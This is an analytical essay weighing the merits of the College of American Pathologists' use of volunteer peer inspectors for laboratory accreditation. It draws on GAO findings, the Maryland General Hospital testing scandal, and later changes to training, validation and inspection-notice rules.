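A laboratory can correct a deficiency on paper without its staff accepting that anything was wrong. CAP's defenders think a supervisor is more likely to accept criticism from an inspector who has to meet the same requirement in their own laboratory, perhaps with an equally small night shift.

Their best story comes from Robert Baisden, a CAP commissioner, who told Ford about a laboratory in Calcutta that already held accreditation from the Indian government. A CAP inspector spent a day and a half in its blood bank and found 22 deficiencies. When the team returned six months later, it found none, and the blood bank's staff asked to see the inspectors separately to thank them "for teaching us how to run a laboratory". The improvement sounds real, but laboratories abroad pay the costs of their own inspection, so this one had a strong reason to correct its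 faults whoever pointed them out.

Herbek (2013), writing as CAP's president, also noted that inspectors sometimes see small gaps in records that suggest a laboratory is short of staff, and that hospital administrators may take this more seriously from "an objective third party". He is probably right, but this is a reason to use outside inspectors, whether or not they are peers. An administrator might well suspect a visiting pathologist of taking the laboratory's side in a budget dispute, and would have less reason to suspect a state inspector.

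Some independent evidence comes from *CLIA Onsite Survey Experience* (2026), for which the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked its members about their most recent inspections. Four respondents commented that inspectors from other public health laboratories, which CAP can arrange, bring more relevant and specialized context. This is plausible, since public health laboratories do work that most hospitals don't. For instance, 18 of the 41 that responded screen newborns for disease. An inspector with only ordinary hospital experience, whether a volunteer or an employee, might not impress their staff.

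### Learning in both directions

According to CAP's manual, inspectors usually share ideas with the laboratory and often take new ones home. Herbek reported that members often say they learn as much from inspecting as from being inspected.

Running Hospital's *Gold standard* (2009), a post on a hospital executive's blog, contains a typical account. Jeffrey Saffitz, the hospital's chief of pathology, said that nearly all the visiting inspectors told him they had learned a great deal and intended to introduce many of his laboratory's practices at their own institutions. Many also wanted to take some of his staff back with them, he said. But Saffitz was celebrating a good inspection of his own department, and the inspectors were presumably being polite as well as sincere. The post records only their intentions, and there is no sign that anybody later checked whether they had adopted the practices.

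The benefit to trainees is easier to believe. Bachner takes senior residents (pathologists in training) on his inspections, and says they call it one of the most memorable parts of their residency because they begin to understand things they had only been taught. David Booker, who chaired CAP's Council on Accreditation in 2012, had inspected almost every part of a laboratory by the end of his training. Few trainees get the chance, though. By Herbek's count, 134 junior members had inspected in the two years to October 2013, compared with 2,389 full members.

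Beal, Kresak and Yachnis tried to provide similar training without the travel. Residents and fellows at the University of Florida took CAP's inspector course, attended four lunchtime seminars and then carried out their own laboratory's self-inspection. An exercise like this can teach trainees the checklists, but not how another laboratory solves the same problem.

There is little research from outside CAP. *Benefits of participating in accreditation surveying* (Lancaster, Braithwaite and Greenfield, 2010) is based on interviews with three senior Australian health executives about what they and their regular employers gained from their part-time work inspecting hospitals. All three had chosen to do this work, so they were likely to see value in it.

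The Joint Commission uses the learning argument against peer inspection. Its 2020 brochure, *Benefits of a System Approach to Laboratory Accreditation*, points out that a peer inspector may see only their own laboratory and one other in two years, while a full-time surveyor can visit 60 to 70 a year. The first figure is a little low, but CAP's own numbers for 2018 come to only about two laboratories for each pathologist who inspected. A laboratory that wants to hear how others handle a problem would probably learn more from a full-time surveyor.

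An employed surveyor, however, has no laboratory to take ideas back to, so the benefit to the inspector's own laboratory depends on using peers. That benefit could be large, though nobody has measured it. If one in ten of the 4,300 inspections in 2018 had led a volunteer to fix something in their own laboratory, that would have been 430 improvements.

### Many specialties at low cost

A university hospital may need ten inspectors for a day, including one who understands chromosome testing and another who understands transplant testing. CAP can borrow both from other laboratories. An accreditor that employed them would have to find them work for the rest of the year and fly them around the country.

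The Joint Commission's figures give a rough idea of what replacing the volunteers would cost. If one employee working alone could inspect 60 to 70 laboratories a year, CAP would have needed only 61 to 72 employees to inspect its 4,300 laboratories in 2018. But no one person is qualified in everything a large laboratory does. If each visit needed four people, it would have needed roughly 250 to 290 employees. At an assumed $200,000 each for salary and travel, they would cost between $49 million and $57 million a year, which is most of the $66.8 million that CAP earned in accreditation fees in 2025.

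This is probably an overestimate, because a larger team finishes sooner. In APHL's survey, CMS sent an average of 1.3 people for 2.7 days. CAP and the other accreditors sent an average of 2.8 people, usually for about a day, so the total labour was similar. Even so, volunteers clearly save CAP a lot of money.

The volunteers' employers bear much of that cost. CAP reimburses the team's expenses, within limits, but the employers lose their staff's work. If ten people from one laboratory each spend one day inspecting and another preparing and travelling, the laboratory loses 20 working days. A contributor to the National Society for Histotechnology (2019), whose members prepare tissue for the microscope, warned colleagues that inspecting "is not an easy job" and involves a significant amount of paperwork. Herbek also admitted that laboratories are short of time.

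In a marketing brochure, the Joint Commission argues that sending staff away to inspect other laboratories is hardest on small or understaffed ones, and says some customers have cut their accreditation costs by up to half by switching to it. An executive at Ascension, a hospital chain, puts her saving at up to 60 per cent compared with a previous accreditor. The brochure doesn't name the accreditors used in these comparisons. If CAP is one of them, the Joint Commission charges less than CAP even though it pays its inspectors and CAP doesn't, and laboratories aren't seeing the savings from volunteers in their fees.

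Employing inspectors doesn't avoid the shortage of qualified people. In February 2023, The Dark Report's *CAP, Joint Commission Under Pressure to Add More Inspectors* described recruitment problems at both organizations and suggested that laboratories were struggling to release staff for CAP inspections. CAP replied that its roster was "not in crisis".

### Frank talk between colleagues

Staff often depart from written procedures because habits change over time and people take shortcuts. In slides on inspection technique, the American Association of Bioanalysts (AAB) advises inspectors to ask hypothetical questions based on problems they have had in their own laboratories. An inspector might mention that her own staff kept skipping a maintenance step until she changed the schedule, and then ask how this laboratory handles that step. A supervisor would find it easier to admit to the same problem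 after hearing this than after being asked whether staff follow the procedure.

A former supervisor who now inspects full time could use the same technique. The peer's advantage is that she will soon be inspected herself. But she can't promise confidentiality, because CAP requires inspectors to cite even minor deficiencies. Staff who understand this will probably speak freely about difficulties that fall short of a deficiency and be careful about anything worse, much as they would with an official.

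Bachner gave Ford an example of how colleagues handle an awkward finding. An inspector on his team had seen a microbiology laboratory's medical director, a very senior pathologist, drinking coffee in the laboratory. Bachner told the inspector to cite it, to say at the summation conference only that "one of the people was drinking coffee", and then to speak to the director privately. The laboratory still got its deficiency, but the director avoided public embarrassment. Critics of peer inspection see this sort of tact as a step towards leniency.

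The clearest evidence against relying on candour comes from Maryland General Hospital, where employees apparently hid altered records from inspectors. CAP afterwards required its laboratories to post instructions telling workers how to report poor practices. A worried technologist can therefore speak up without trusting the inspection team.

In APHL's survey, three of the 13 laboratories inspected by CAP or another accreditor challenged a finding at the closing session, compared with two of the 28 inspected by CMS. After the final report, three of the 13 challenged a finding, and all three said that it made a difference, while none of the 28 challenged one. Laboratories may feel freer to disagree with an accreditor than with the government, or the accreditors' inspectors may have made more mistakes, but the numbers are too small to tell.

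### The reply from accreditors that employ their inspectors

The Joint Commission's surveyors must have a master's degree, experience in at least three laboratory specialties and five years in laboratory management. So they have done the work, even if they no longer do it. CAP similarly considers its use of staff inspectors consistent with peer review because they have performed and supervised laboratory testing.

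Rival accreditors argue mainly that their inspectors are more consistent. The Joint Commission concedes that its surveyors vary somewhat, but says they interpret the standards more uniformly because it employs and continually trains them. It reports that laboratories which switched to it had found some peer inspectors good and others too punitive, particularly when a laboratory met a requirement differently from the inspectors' own. This account is second-hand, and the laboratories had chosen to leave a competitor. But the complaint is plausible, because someone who knows one laboratory very well may mistake its habits for the standard. CAP tells its inspectors not to do this, which suggests that some of them do.

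The president of the Accreditation Commission for Health Care (ACHC), another accreditor, makes a harsher version of this criticism. In ACHC's *Surveyor Newsletter 2025*, José Domingos says that using a customer's staff to perform surveys is one of the practices that give "an illusion of rigor". He doesn't name CAP and offers no evidence.

APHL's members have less to gain from the answer, and they rated government inspectors higher. In 2025, they agreed that inspectors knew the regulations in 83 per cent of ratings for accreditors' inspectors, 92 per cent for CMS's surveyors and 100 per cent for state agencies' surveyors. APHL didn't separate CAP's inspectors from those of other accreditors, and CAP had inspected only four of the responding laboratories, so the comparison is weak evidence about peer inspectors in particular. Accreditors' inspectors did worst on answering questions about how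 to fix deficiencies, at 74 per cent against 91 per cent for CMS's surveyors. That is still awkward for CAP, because practising colleagues ought to be especially good at answering such questions.

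## The case against: inspectors who are volunteers, neighbours and colleagues

The most serious criticism of peer inspection comes from the GAO, Congress's auditor, which, unlike CAP's rivals, does not compete for laboratories' business. The GAO's *Clinical Lab Quality* (2006) has a passage headed "Use of Volunteer Surveyors by CAP Raises Concerns". One of its directors repeated the criticism to a House subcommittee in the GAO's *Clinical Labs* (2006), as one of six weaknesses in laboratory oversight. The GAO objected that CAP's inspectors had little training or practice, that many worked near the laboratories they inspected, and that they often took orders from their own boss during an inspection. It also thought that inspectors of every kind sometimes taught laboratories when they should have cited them.

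The GAO prepared the report between January 2005 and May 2006. It analysed federal data on inspections and proficiency testing, and interviewed officials from CMS, ten state agencies and the three largest accreditors. For a first-hand account of CAP's inspections, it also spoke to 9 of the 36 inspectors who had visited the laboratory at Maryland General Hospital between 1999 and 2003. Because all nine had inspected the same notorious laboratory, their accounts can't show how common any practice was among CAP's volunteers. But they were describing their own programme and had no obvious reason to disparage it.

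### What the inspectors found at Maryland General

The Maryland laboratory issued its questionable HIV and hepatitis results between June 2002 and August 2003, according to a statement in the Congressional Record (2004). CAP inspected it in 2003, while it was still issuing them. The 13-member team cited nine deficiencies, according to Westgard's *Maryland General*, an article on a laboratory quality control website that draws on CAP's later testimony to Congress. Among other things, the laboratory had failed to carry out its quality improvement plan as designed, and its medical director had failed to monitor performance and quality control.

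The team seems to have been willing to criticize a colleague, since it cited the director for neglecting the very thing that was going wrong. But it didn't discover that the HIV and hepatitis results were unreliable. According to *Maryland lab case* in CAP's own magazine, *CAP Today*, the altered control results fell within the acceptable range, so an inspector who read them would have seen nothing wrong. The laboratory also ignored confirmatory tests that contradicted its own results. An inspector who followed a few positive HIV specimens through to confirmation might have noticed the disagreement, if the laboratory had kept the confirmatory results and the inspector had happened to choose patients whose results conflicted.

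Staff may tell a visiting colleague about everyday difficulties, but it seems that nobody at Maryland General told the 2003 team about the problems with the equipment, though staff had complained about it repeatedly. A worker later testified that she and her colleagues had been afraid of losing their jobs. One complaint had reached the state health department in July 2002, but witnesses told Congress that the state and CAP didn't share information about complaints, so the team probably didn't know about it.

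CAP's later experience also suggests that laboratory workers had been withholding concerns. After its complaint posters went up in October 2004, CAP received an average of 22 complaints a month for the rest of the year, up from 11 a month in the previous nine. The Joint Commission replied that its own laboratory complaints had risen from 44 in 2004 to 69 in 2005 without any poster, so publicity about the scandal may explain part of CAP's increase. Still, CAP substantiated 70 of the complaints it received in 2004, up from 40 the year before.

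Paid inspectors did no better than CAP's volunteers in Maryland. The complaint gave the state agency a reason to look for trouble, but its 2002 investigation missed the faulty testing. The state's health secretary said afterwards that the complaint had been too vague to lead inspectors to the problem. In October 2002 the state did cite the laboratory's director over quality assurance, so its employees came about as close as CAP's volunteers to finding out what was happening.

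CAP's decision after the inspection is harder to defend than the inspection. It gave the laboratory a certificate reading "Accredited with Distinction", which meant only that the laboratory had met CAP's extra requirements as well as the federal ones, though it sounds like a high mark. CAP generally accepts documents as proof that a laboratory has corrected its faults, and a laboratory that falsified its control records could presumably have falsified its corrections too. After a finding that the director wasn't monitoring quality, CAP would have learned more from a second visit than from more documents.

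A complaint in December 2003 from Christine Turner, a technician at the laboratory, finally led to the investigations that confirmed the problem. State investigators visited in January 2004 but didn't tell CAP, whose officials learned of the case from the press on 11 March. CAP then ran its own investigation and revoked the laboratory's accreditation in two testing areas. The Advocate's *Maryland hospital faces congressional review over HIV test scandal* (2004) reports that witnesses at the first hearing blamed faulty equipment, ignored complaints and poor communication between the inspecting bodies. Elijah Cummings, the Maryland congressman who had asked for the hearings, gave a longer list of causes at the 2006 hearing, published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *Clinical Lab Quality* (2007). His list included an emphasis on "collegiality and education" at the expense of aggressive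 investigation.

### Little training and little practice

In 2006 CAP encouraged its volunteers to take training every three years but didn't require it. By CAP's figures, two-thirds of recent inspectors had taken no formal training in the previous three to five years. Two of the nine inspectors whom the GAO interviewed had skipped the training because it was optional, and another two said nobody had told them about it. Three thought it should be compulsory, though some wondered whether busy laboratory staff would have time.

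CAP was about to make training compulsory, but the course would last only one or two days. State inspectors had five days of basic training followed by advanced courses, and COLA's had a five-week orientation and 20 hours of further education every year. CAP trained its own 11 staff inspectors for six months before letting them inspect alone, so it evidently thought that inspecting took some time to learn. But a staff inspector may have to cover a whole small laboratory, while a volunteer can usually stick to a section he or she already knows.

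Volunteers also had little chance to learn by doing. They inspected about one laboratory a year, while full-time inspectors elsewhere inspected between 30 and about 200.

Practice matters because inspecting differs from laboratory work. Officials in two states told the GAO that their inspectors had found quality control records, supposedly filled in over a long period, all in the same handwriting and colour of ink. A technologist who is excellent at running controls may not think to ask whether somebody wrote up the whole log in one evening. An inspector who has read 200 sets of records probably finds that easier to spot. Volunteers can notice such problems too. A CAP inspector told the GAO about a pathologist who had tidied and signed about three months of quality control records the night before an inspection.

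### Neighbours and subordinates

CAP told the GAO that inspectors from nearby laboratories carried out 57 per cent of its inspections in 2004. Inspectors who had to fly in carried out the other 43 per cent. The inspectors who visited the Maryland laboratory between 1999 and 2003 worked between 5 and 42 miles from it.

Distance is only a rough guide to how well pathologists know each other, but neighbours are more likely to have mutual friends, to receive specimens from the same doctors, or to want a job at the other's hospital one day. The GAO concluded that such relationships created "the appearance of a conflict of interest" and could undermine the integrity of inspections. It did not report a case in which an inspector had let off a friend.

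More specifically, the GAO worried about how CAP put its teams together. The leader was typically a pathologist who directed another laboratory in the community and brought several of their own employees. Suppose a technologist on the team finds that the laboratory has been using a chemical past its expiry date, and wants to cite a deficiency. Her leader thinks a recommendation would be enough. He is also her boss at their own laboratory, where he decides her shifts and perhaps her promotion, so she may well give way. According to the GAO, a recommendation did not appear in the inspection report, so CAP might never have learned of the disagreement.

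Several of the inspectors' comments had raised this concern. CAP revised its conflict-of-interest policy in April 2006 and told everyone involved in an inspection to stay objective. The GAO didn't think this dealt with the problem, and it was right. The technologist in the example is already objective, but she needs a way to record her finding without her boss's approval.

An employed inspector can also have an overbearing boss, but that boss doesn't run a nearby laboratory that a similar team will inspect.

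### Teaching instead of citing

An inspector who wants to help a laboratory may leave its faults out of the report. Suppose a new technologist has been recording control results without comparing them with their limits. The inspector shows her how, and she does it correctly for the rest of the day. The problem seems solved, and citing it would feel like punishing her for learning. But if the inspector doesn't cite it, CAP won't ask for proof that she kept doing it correctly, the laboratory may never check the results it released earlier, and the next inspection team won't know to look for the problem.

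The number of deficiencies cited also becomes a less reliable measure of quality. Suppose one team finds ten faults in a laboratory and cites them all, while another team finds the same ten in a second laboratory but cites only six and explains the other four in conversation. The second laboratory will appear to have 40 per cent fewer faults.

A CAP inspector with more than 30 years of laboratory experience told the GAO that most pathologists, who usually led the teams, saw inspections as educational rather than as assessments of compliance. Another said that some team leaders stressed education more than others. These are two people's impressions, and they don't show how many deficiencies CAP's teams left out.

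The GAO had better evidence about state inspectors. Officials in one state said their inspectors would teach laboratory staff, especially new ones, rather than cite a condition-level deficiency (CMS's term for a serious or systemic breach). Officials in two others said their inspectors considered a laboratory's past record when deciding what to cite. In one case, a laboratory worker had mixed up patients' samples and a patient had died after a transfusion. The laboratory had made extensive corrections by the time the state inspector arrived, so the agency cited only a lesser deficiency for errors in documentation. CMS told the GAO that because the laboratory had already dealt with the problem, there was essentially no serious deficiency left to cite. CAP's current rule is stricter, at least for faults that a laboratory corrects during the inspection, which inspectors must still cite.

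The states' figures for 2004 varied far more than chance would explain. Connecticut's inspectors reported no condition-level deficiencies in 140 laboratories, while South Carolina's reported them in about 36 out of 143. At the national rate of 6.3 per cent, each state would have had about nine such laboratories. South Carolina's laboratories may have been worse, but the GAO, drawing on interviews, attributed at least some of the variation to how states inspected. CMS partly blamed the lack of a prescriptive checklist like the one CAP's volunteers have.

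CMS also put education first in its own decisions. For the first two years after stricter quality control rules took effect, it told state inspectors to mention breaches in a covering letter instead of the inspection report, and it then extended this period by about two years. The same state agencies inspected nursing homes purely as regulators. So inspectors' habit of teaching laboratories seems to come from how the government set up laboratory inspection, and not just from colleagues being kind to each other.

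CAP's instructions warn inspectors against a "punitive attitude", and the script that CAP gave team leaders in 2023 still said that finding deficiencies was not the primary objective. Yet inspectors must not overlook a deficiency because it is minor. An inspector can follow all of these instructions by being friendly in conversation and strict on paper, but that is difficult for someone who inspects once a year. An inspector who remembers only the general spirit of the instructions will probably cite too few deficiencies.

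### The replies from CAP, its rivals and CMS

CAP's president, Thomas Sodeman, answered the GAO in a letter dated 16 May 2006, arguing mainly that it had "no factual evidence" that CAP's inspectors were less effective than anyone else's. He was right, because the GAO had compared days of training and numbers of inspections, but not what volunteers and employees found when they inspected similar laboratories. Its figures on the serious deficiencies that accreditors had missed combined all six accreditors. The GAO's reply to the letter again cited training and experience, and offered no comparison of results.

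Sodeman added that the available evidence suggested CAP's system was comparable to others. He pointed to proficiency testing, in which he said CAP-accredited laboratories generally did better than the rest. The GAO's figures partly support him. The fairest comparison is with the Joint Commission, because both mainly inspected hospital laboratories.

| Accreditor | Laboratories failing proficiency testing, 1999 | Laboratories failing proficiency testing, 2003 |
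|---|---|---|
| CAP | 4.1% | 6.8% |
| Joint Commission | 6.6% | 7.8% |

CAP's laboratories did better in proficiency testing in both years, although the gap shrank from 2.5 percentage points to 1. But this is weak evidence about CAP's inspectors, because laboratories choose their accreditor. Sodeman himself wrote that laboratories which volunteer for CAP's stricter requirements show a dedication to quality. If so, they might have done just as well with other inspectors.

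He also argued that education and regulation don't conflict, because a laboratory learns by having its faults identified and correcting them. This is a good reply to anyone who wants inspectors to stop teaching, but it doesn't address the GAO's evidence about inspectors who explain a fault instead of citing it. Sodeman said that CAP had always had rules against conflicts of interest and had recently tightened them. He listed other changes that CAP had begun after the Maryland case, including compulsory training and unannounced inspections.

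According to Cummings's account in the House Committee on Government Reform's record, witnesses from CAP and CMS testified in 2004 that they had never seen a case as extreme as Maryland. They thought it an aberration, partly because the laboratory had gone to such lengths to hide its problems. This is a good argument, because an inspector has to assume that most records are honest. Checking each one for forgery would leave no time for anything else. But CAP and CMS couldn't say with any certainty that the same thing wouldn't happen elsewhere, and their inspectors would have had trouble detecting it if it did.

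Among the other accreditors, COLA's chief executive applauded the GAO for recognizing the importance of "trained, professional surveyors", and mentioned that COLA employed all of its own. But he defended education as firmly as CAP did, and pointed out that whistleblowers, not inspectors arriving at short notice, had exposed the problems in Maryland. The Joint Commission's president didn't discuss volunteers in his letter. He wrote that most laboratories with repeated serious deficiencies were taking risks they hadn't recognized or wrongly thought justified, and that punishing them would encourage them to cover up problems. But the Maryland laboratory hid its problems from inspectors whom critics considered too collegial, so a gentle approach doesn't guarantee openness.

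CMS agreed that regulation should be the primary goal of inspections and promised more training for state inspectors. It maintained that "objective review and feedback are the bedrock of education" and that an educational approach didn't stop inspectors from finding deficiencies. The GAO complained that CMS had ignored its evidence about the accreditors.

### Which criticisms apply to paid inspectors too

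Much of what the GAO criticized in CAP's inspections, it also found in inspections by employees.

| Criticism | CAP's volunteers | Paid inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Little practice | About one inspection a year | 30 to about 200 a year |
| Little training | Optional until mid-2006, then one or two days | Five days for state inspectors, five weeks for COLA's |
| Ties to the laboratory | 57 per cent of inspections by people from nearby laboratories | The GAO reported no similar problem |
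| Pressure from a boss on the team | Leaders often brought their own employees | Possible, but the boss doesn't run another laboratory |
| Teaching instead of citing | Two inspectors described a heavy emphasis on education | Officials in several states described it, and CMS sometimes required it |
| Advance warning | Seven weeks on average in 2004 | From none in New York to 12 weeks at COLA |
| Missing the falsified records in Maryland | Yes, in 2003 | Yes, in 2002 |

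Inspectors' lack of practice is the only one of these problems that is hard to avoid with volunteers, because people with full-time jobs elsewhere can't inspect 30 laboratories a year. CAP could lengthen the training if employers would release their staff for it. It could also build teams from several laboratories, so that nobody inspects under their own boss, and send them from farther away, as it already did for 43 per cent of inspections. Such teams would cost more and take more organizing. They would reduce the ties between inspectors and laboratories but not remove them, because pathology is a small profession.

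The GAO made 13 recommendations to CMS but did not recommend ending the use of volunteer inspectors. It asked CMS to ensure that education didn't prevent inspectors of any kind from reporting deficiencies, and to have almost all validation inspections of accreditors' work done independently.

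## The middle position: peers checked by staff and government

After the GAO's report, CAP kept its volunteer inspectors but added more checks on their work, and CMS continued to accept their inspections in place of its own. Some checks prepare inspectors before a visit, and others correct their reports afterwards. In a few inspections, a CAP employee accompanies the volunteers and separately inspects part of the laboratory. CAP has strengthened several of these checks since 2006, but it has largely given up the surprise inspections it introduced that year.

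### What changed between 2007 and 2023

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) issued an edition of its accreditation manual in July 2007, soon after the reforms that followed the Maryland case. Comparing it with the 2018 and 2023 manuals gives rough dates for the main changes, though a rule may have changed some time before or after CAP revised the text.

| Check | 2007 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
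| Inspector training | Separate options for leaders and team members | Compulsory, with a test | Compulsory, with no mention of a separate test |
| Notice of routine US visits | Tips for handling unannounced inspections | Unannounced, and the leader must never reveal the date | Unannounced, but without the sentence forbidding the leader to reveal the date |
| Staff inspectors | Inspect some laboratories | May inspect hospitals with up to 100 beds | May inspect hospitals with up to 150 beds |
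| Inspections of hospital groups | Available as an option | A CAP specialist helps to plan them | A CAP specialist also joins the team |
| Internal validation inspections | None listed | None listed | CAP selects a few at random |
| Accreditation Committee | Decides the harder cases | Decides every case | Decides every case |

A regional commissioner looks after a fixed group of laboratories and may know their directors. The committee now decides every case, so no laboratory's accreditation depends on one commissioner's view.

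### Training and feedback

Compulsory training addresses the GAO's complaint that most of the recent inspectors had taken no formal course for years. By 2018 new inspectors had to take an online course and pass a test, with three attempts allowed, before their first inspection. CAP updated the course every year but only encouraged inspectors to look at it again, and its wording in 2023 was similar. A pathologist who took the course once could therefore still be inspecting years later, using checklists that CAP had revised several times.

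A course can teach an inspector when to cite a deficiency, but it can't replace the experience of inspecting 30 laboratories a year. CAP partly makes up for this by giving volunteers more information. Since the 2022 edition, for example, each inspector's own checklist has included the deficiencies that the last team found.

After the accreditation decision, CAP gives team leaders feedback that also includes the laboratory's comments on their inspection. The 2018 manual's chapter on what inspectors do after a visit describes no such procedure, although commissioners were already supposed to give volunteers feedback. The feedback should help, but slowly, because a volunteer who leads one inspection a year gets one set of comments a year, some weeks after the visit.

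### Complaints from laboratory staff

The complaint notice that CAP requires in every laboratory addresses a different weakness, which is that an inspector sees the laboratory perhaps one day every two years. Staff are there most days and may know that somebody is altering records. Complaints to CAP doubled after the notices went up, though perhaps not only because of them.

When CAP receives a complaint, it can ask the laboratory for information, search the laboratory's past inspection and proficiency testing results, or send inspectors. A committee of CAP volunteers then decides whether the evidence supports the complaint. CAP must report every complaint it substantiates to the appropriate oversight agencies. This should help prevent a repeat of the Maryland case, in which the state and CAP didn't share what they knew.

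CAP doesn't tell the laboratory who complained unless that person agrees. But it does tell the director about the complaint, and in a section with three technologists, the director may be able to work out who complained about a particular instrument. Telling the director also gives a dishonest laboratory some warning, even though any inspection that follows is unannounced. Laboratories must now have a written procedure for employees to raise concerns with management, but this would not have helped much at Maryland General, where management ignored the complaints.

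### Where CAP sends its own employees

Staff inspectors address two of the GAO's criticisms, because they inspect often enough to become good at it and don't work for a neighbouring laboratory. In 2018 CAP offered them to hospitals with up to 100 beds, and by 2023 it had raised the limit to 150. To qualify, a hospital must do only basic testing. Staff inspectors also visit branch laboratories more than 15 miles, or 30 minutes' drive, from the main one.

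These laboratories need specialists least. CAP has a good reason to send employees there, because a generalist would struggle to judge a molecular laboratory, but it means that CAP uses its most practised inspectors mainly where the testing is simplest. Small hospitals can also choose whether to ask for an employee inspector, so CAP isn't directing its employees to the laboratories where it most distrusts the volunteers.

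The exception is the inspection of a whole hospital group by one team. In 2018 a CAP specialist assessed how closely the laboratories worked together, helped plan the visit and helped the team leader prepare a closing presentation. By 2023 CAP also wanted the specialist to inspect as an active member of the team. This gives the team at least one person who doesn't report to the team leader in their regular job. It should also help the volunteers interpret requirements consistently across the hospitals.

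### Second thoughts about recommendations

CAP's reviewers now see inspectors' recommendations, which the GAO had worried would never reach them. Each inspector writes the recommendations on yellow pages, which go back to headquarters with the pink pages that list deficiencies.

CAP has also made its wording firmer. In 2018 it told laboratories that it might convert recommendations into deficiencies. By 2023 it said that a recommendation "will be changed" if the inspector should have cited a deficiency instead. The laboratory must then respond, and the converted item appears in the letter announcing its accreditation.

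How well this works depends on what the inspector writes. A technologist whose boss talks her out of citing an expired chemical might write "replace expired reagents promptly", and a commissioner would probably recognize the problem. But if she writes "consider arranging reagents by expiry date", that looks like harmless advice about shelving, and the commissioner has no reason to convert it to a citation. If she only gives the advice aloud, the commissioner won't see it in the report.

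### Internal validation inspections

Finding what inspectors leave out requires someone else to look at the same laboratory. By 2023 CAP was randomly selecting a small number of on-site inspections for what it calls an internal validation inspection. A staff inspector joins the volunteers, observes how they use the checklists and other tools, and asks them how CAP could improve the process. The staff inspector also independently checks the laboratory against 20 checklist requirements, then compares the results with the team's and reconciles any differences.

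This comparison is fairer than one with a government validation inspection, because the volunteers and the employee see the same laboratory on the same day and apply the same checklist. Government inspectors may come up to 90 days after CAP's inspection, by which time the laboratory could have corrected some faults or developed new ones. They also apply the CLIA regulations instead of CAP's requirements. If the volunteers accept a record that the employee cites, CAP can ask them both why while they still have the record in front of them.

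But 20 requirements are few in a laboratory with 1,200 or more. If a team had missed deficiencies on 12 of 1,200 requirements, or 1 per cent, and the staff inspector chose 20 requirements at random, the chance of choosing at least one that the team had got wrong would be about

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

The comparison would find nothing wrong with that team more than four times in five. The results would be more useful if CAP combined them. Over 100 such inspections, staff inspectors would check 2,000 requirements and could expect to find about 20 misses, enough for a rough estimate of how often volunteers overlook something. CAP's manual doesn't specify how many inspections CAP selects each year, how the staff inspector picks the 20 requirements, or what the comparisons have found.

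CAP tells the team leader in advance that a CAP employee will be checking the team's work, and a larger sample wouldn't solve that problem. The warning gives volunteers every reason to prepare carefully and cite whatever they find. The exercise therefore measures how well a team can inspect while CAP is watching, and a team that is usually lenient with neighbouring laboratories could do very well. The exercise also wouldn't help detect convincingly falsified records, because the employee would read the same records as the volunteers.

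CAP describes the exercise as quality assurance and uses it partly to collect good ideas for the training course. It seems well designed for that, but it is weak evidence about leniency, and CAP runs it on its own programme. The main outside check is still the government's validation inspection, which laboratories must accept at any time during working hours. These inspections have found serious faults that accreditors missed.

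### How much warning laboratories get

In 2004 laboratories had an average of seven weeks' notice of a CAP inspection, which gave them plenty of time to prepare. From 2006 CAP made routine inspections unannounced, though it still arranged dates with some laboratories, including those abroad and first-time applicants.

Even then, a laboratory could partly predict when an unannounced inspection would happen. The inspection had to fall within the 90 days before the laboratory's accreditation anniversary, and CAP avoided federal holidays and any blackout dates the laboratory had given it. Ninety days contain a little over 60 working days, so a laboratory that blocked out ten would know that the team would come on one of the remaining 50 or so. If the team had not come by the last week, the laboratory could be almost certain of an inspection that week.

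The team leader also phoned an hour before arriving, for security reasons, and CAP advised laboratories to plan what they would do when the call came. In an hour, a laboratory could throw away an expired chemical or fetch a supervisor, but it could not reconstruct a year of missing records. The leader could also contact the laboratory earlier to discuss logistics. In 2018 CAP told leaders that they "must never" reveal the inspection date in these discussions, but it had dropped that sentence by 2023. By then the logistics included whether to inspect in person or by video, which is hard to settle without giving the laboratory some idea of the date.

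Despite these limits, surprise inspections had some value. The pathologist who tidied up three months of quality control records just before an inspection needed only one late night because he knew the date. If the inspectors could have come at any time in a 90-day window, he would have had to keep the records in order for up to three months, which is close to doing the job properly.

When the Covid emergency was about to end in May 2023, CAP announced two notice periods for inspections, according to its *CAP Accreditation Inspection Updates* (2023). Laboratories in institutions accredited by the Joint Commission would still get one hour's notice, because CAP's agreement with the Joint Commission required it. Other laboratories subject to CLIA would get two weeks. CAP's 2023 manual still described routine inspections of established US laboratories as unannounced, so it was at best out of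 date by that summer.

CAP then asked for the remaining restriction to be lifted. On 30 May 2025, the Joint Commission agreed to allow up to 14 days' notice (College of American Pathologists, *Lab Inspection Notification Policy Reached by CAP, The Joint Commission*, 2025). It made the same change for laboratories that it inspects itself (Joint Commission, *Effective June 2*, 2025). Complaint inspections and follow-up visits to check on earlier breaches remain unannounced.

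Donald Karcher, CAP's president, said that notice gives laboratories time to arrange staffing while "maintaining inspection integrity". Notice certainly helps with staffing. A laboratory may need its supervisors to answer questions and fetch records while the rest of the staff keep testing, and an inspection goes badly if the one person who understands an instrument is on holiday. Whether notice maintains integrity is more doubtful. Two weeks' notice won't let an honest laboratory repair a control test that it skipped a year ago, but it gives a dishonest one time to fill in the missing entry. Any laboratory can also use the time to clear out expired supplies and put its best people on the rota.

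CMS sets two weeks as the maximum notice, according to the College of American Pathologists (CAP), whose page for inspectors says that laboratories will hear "up to" two weeks ahead, so CAP could apparently give less. CMS has been stricter about inspections of healthcare facilities. In a June fact sheet, CMS (2026) complained that some accreditors were warning these facilities before inspections, against its policy. The accompanying rule requires unannounced inspections of healthcare providers, according to *CMS Issues Final Rule on Accrediting Organization Oversight*, a summary from AAMC, the association that represents US medical schools. The rule takes effect on 16 June 2027, according to its published text (CMS, 2026). The two weeks' notice for laboratories comes from separate CMS guidance, and it is not obvious why surprise should matter less in a laboratory than on a ward.

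### Inspection by video and from documents

In 2023 CAP offered virtual inspection by video to laboratories in good standing that were renewing their accreditation. It could require an in-person visit afterwards, at no charge. For laboratories abroad that were not subject to CLIA, virtual inspection was a temporary response to the pandemic. Laboratories abroad with a CLIA certificate still needed an on-site inspection.

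Video works well for reading documents and interviewing a director, but inspectors can't easily notice what happens off camera. CAP also told them not to use cameras in patient areas, for privacy, so they could ask a nurse how she performs a bedside glucose test but couldn't watch her do it. If inspectors don't have to travel, though, a leader could recruit specialists from the other side of the country, and fewer inspectors would come from near the laboratory.

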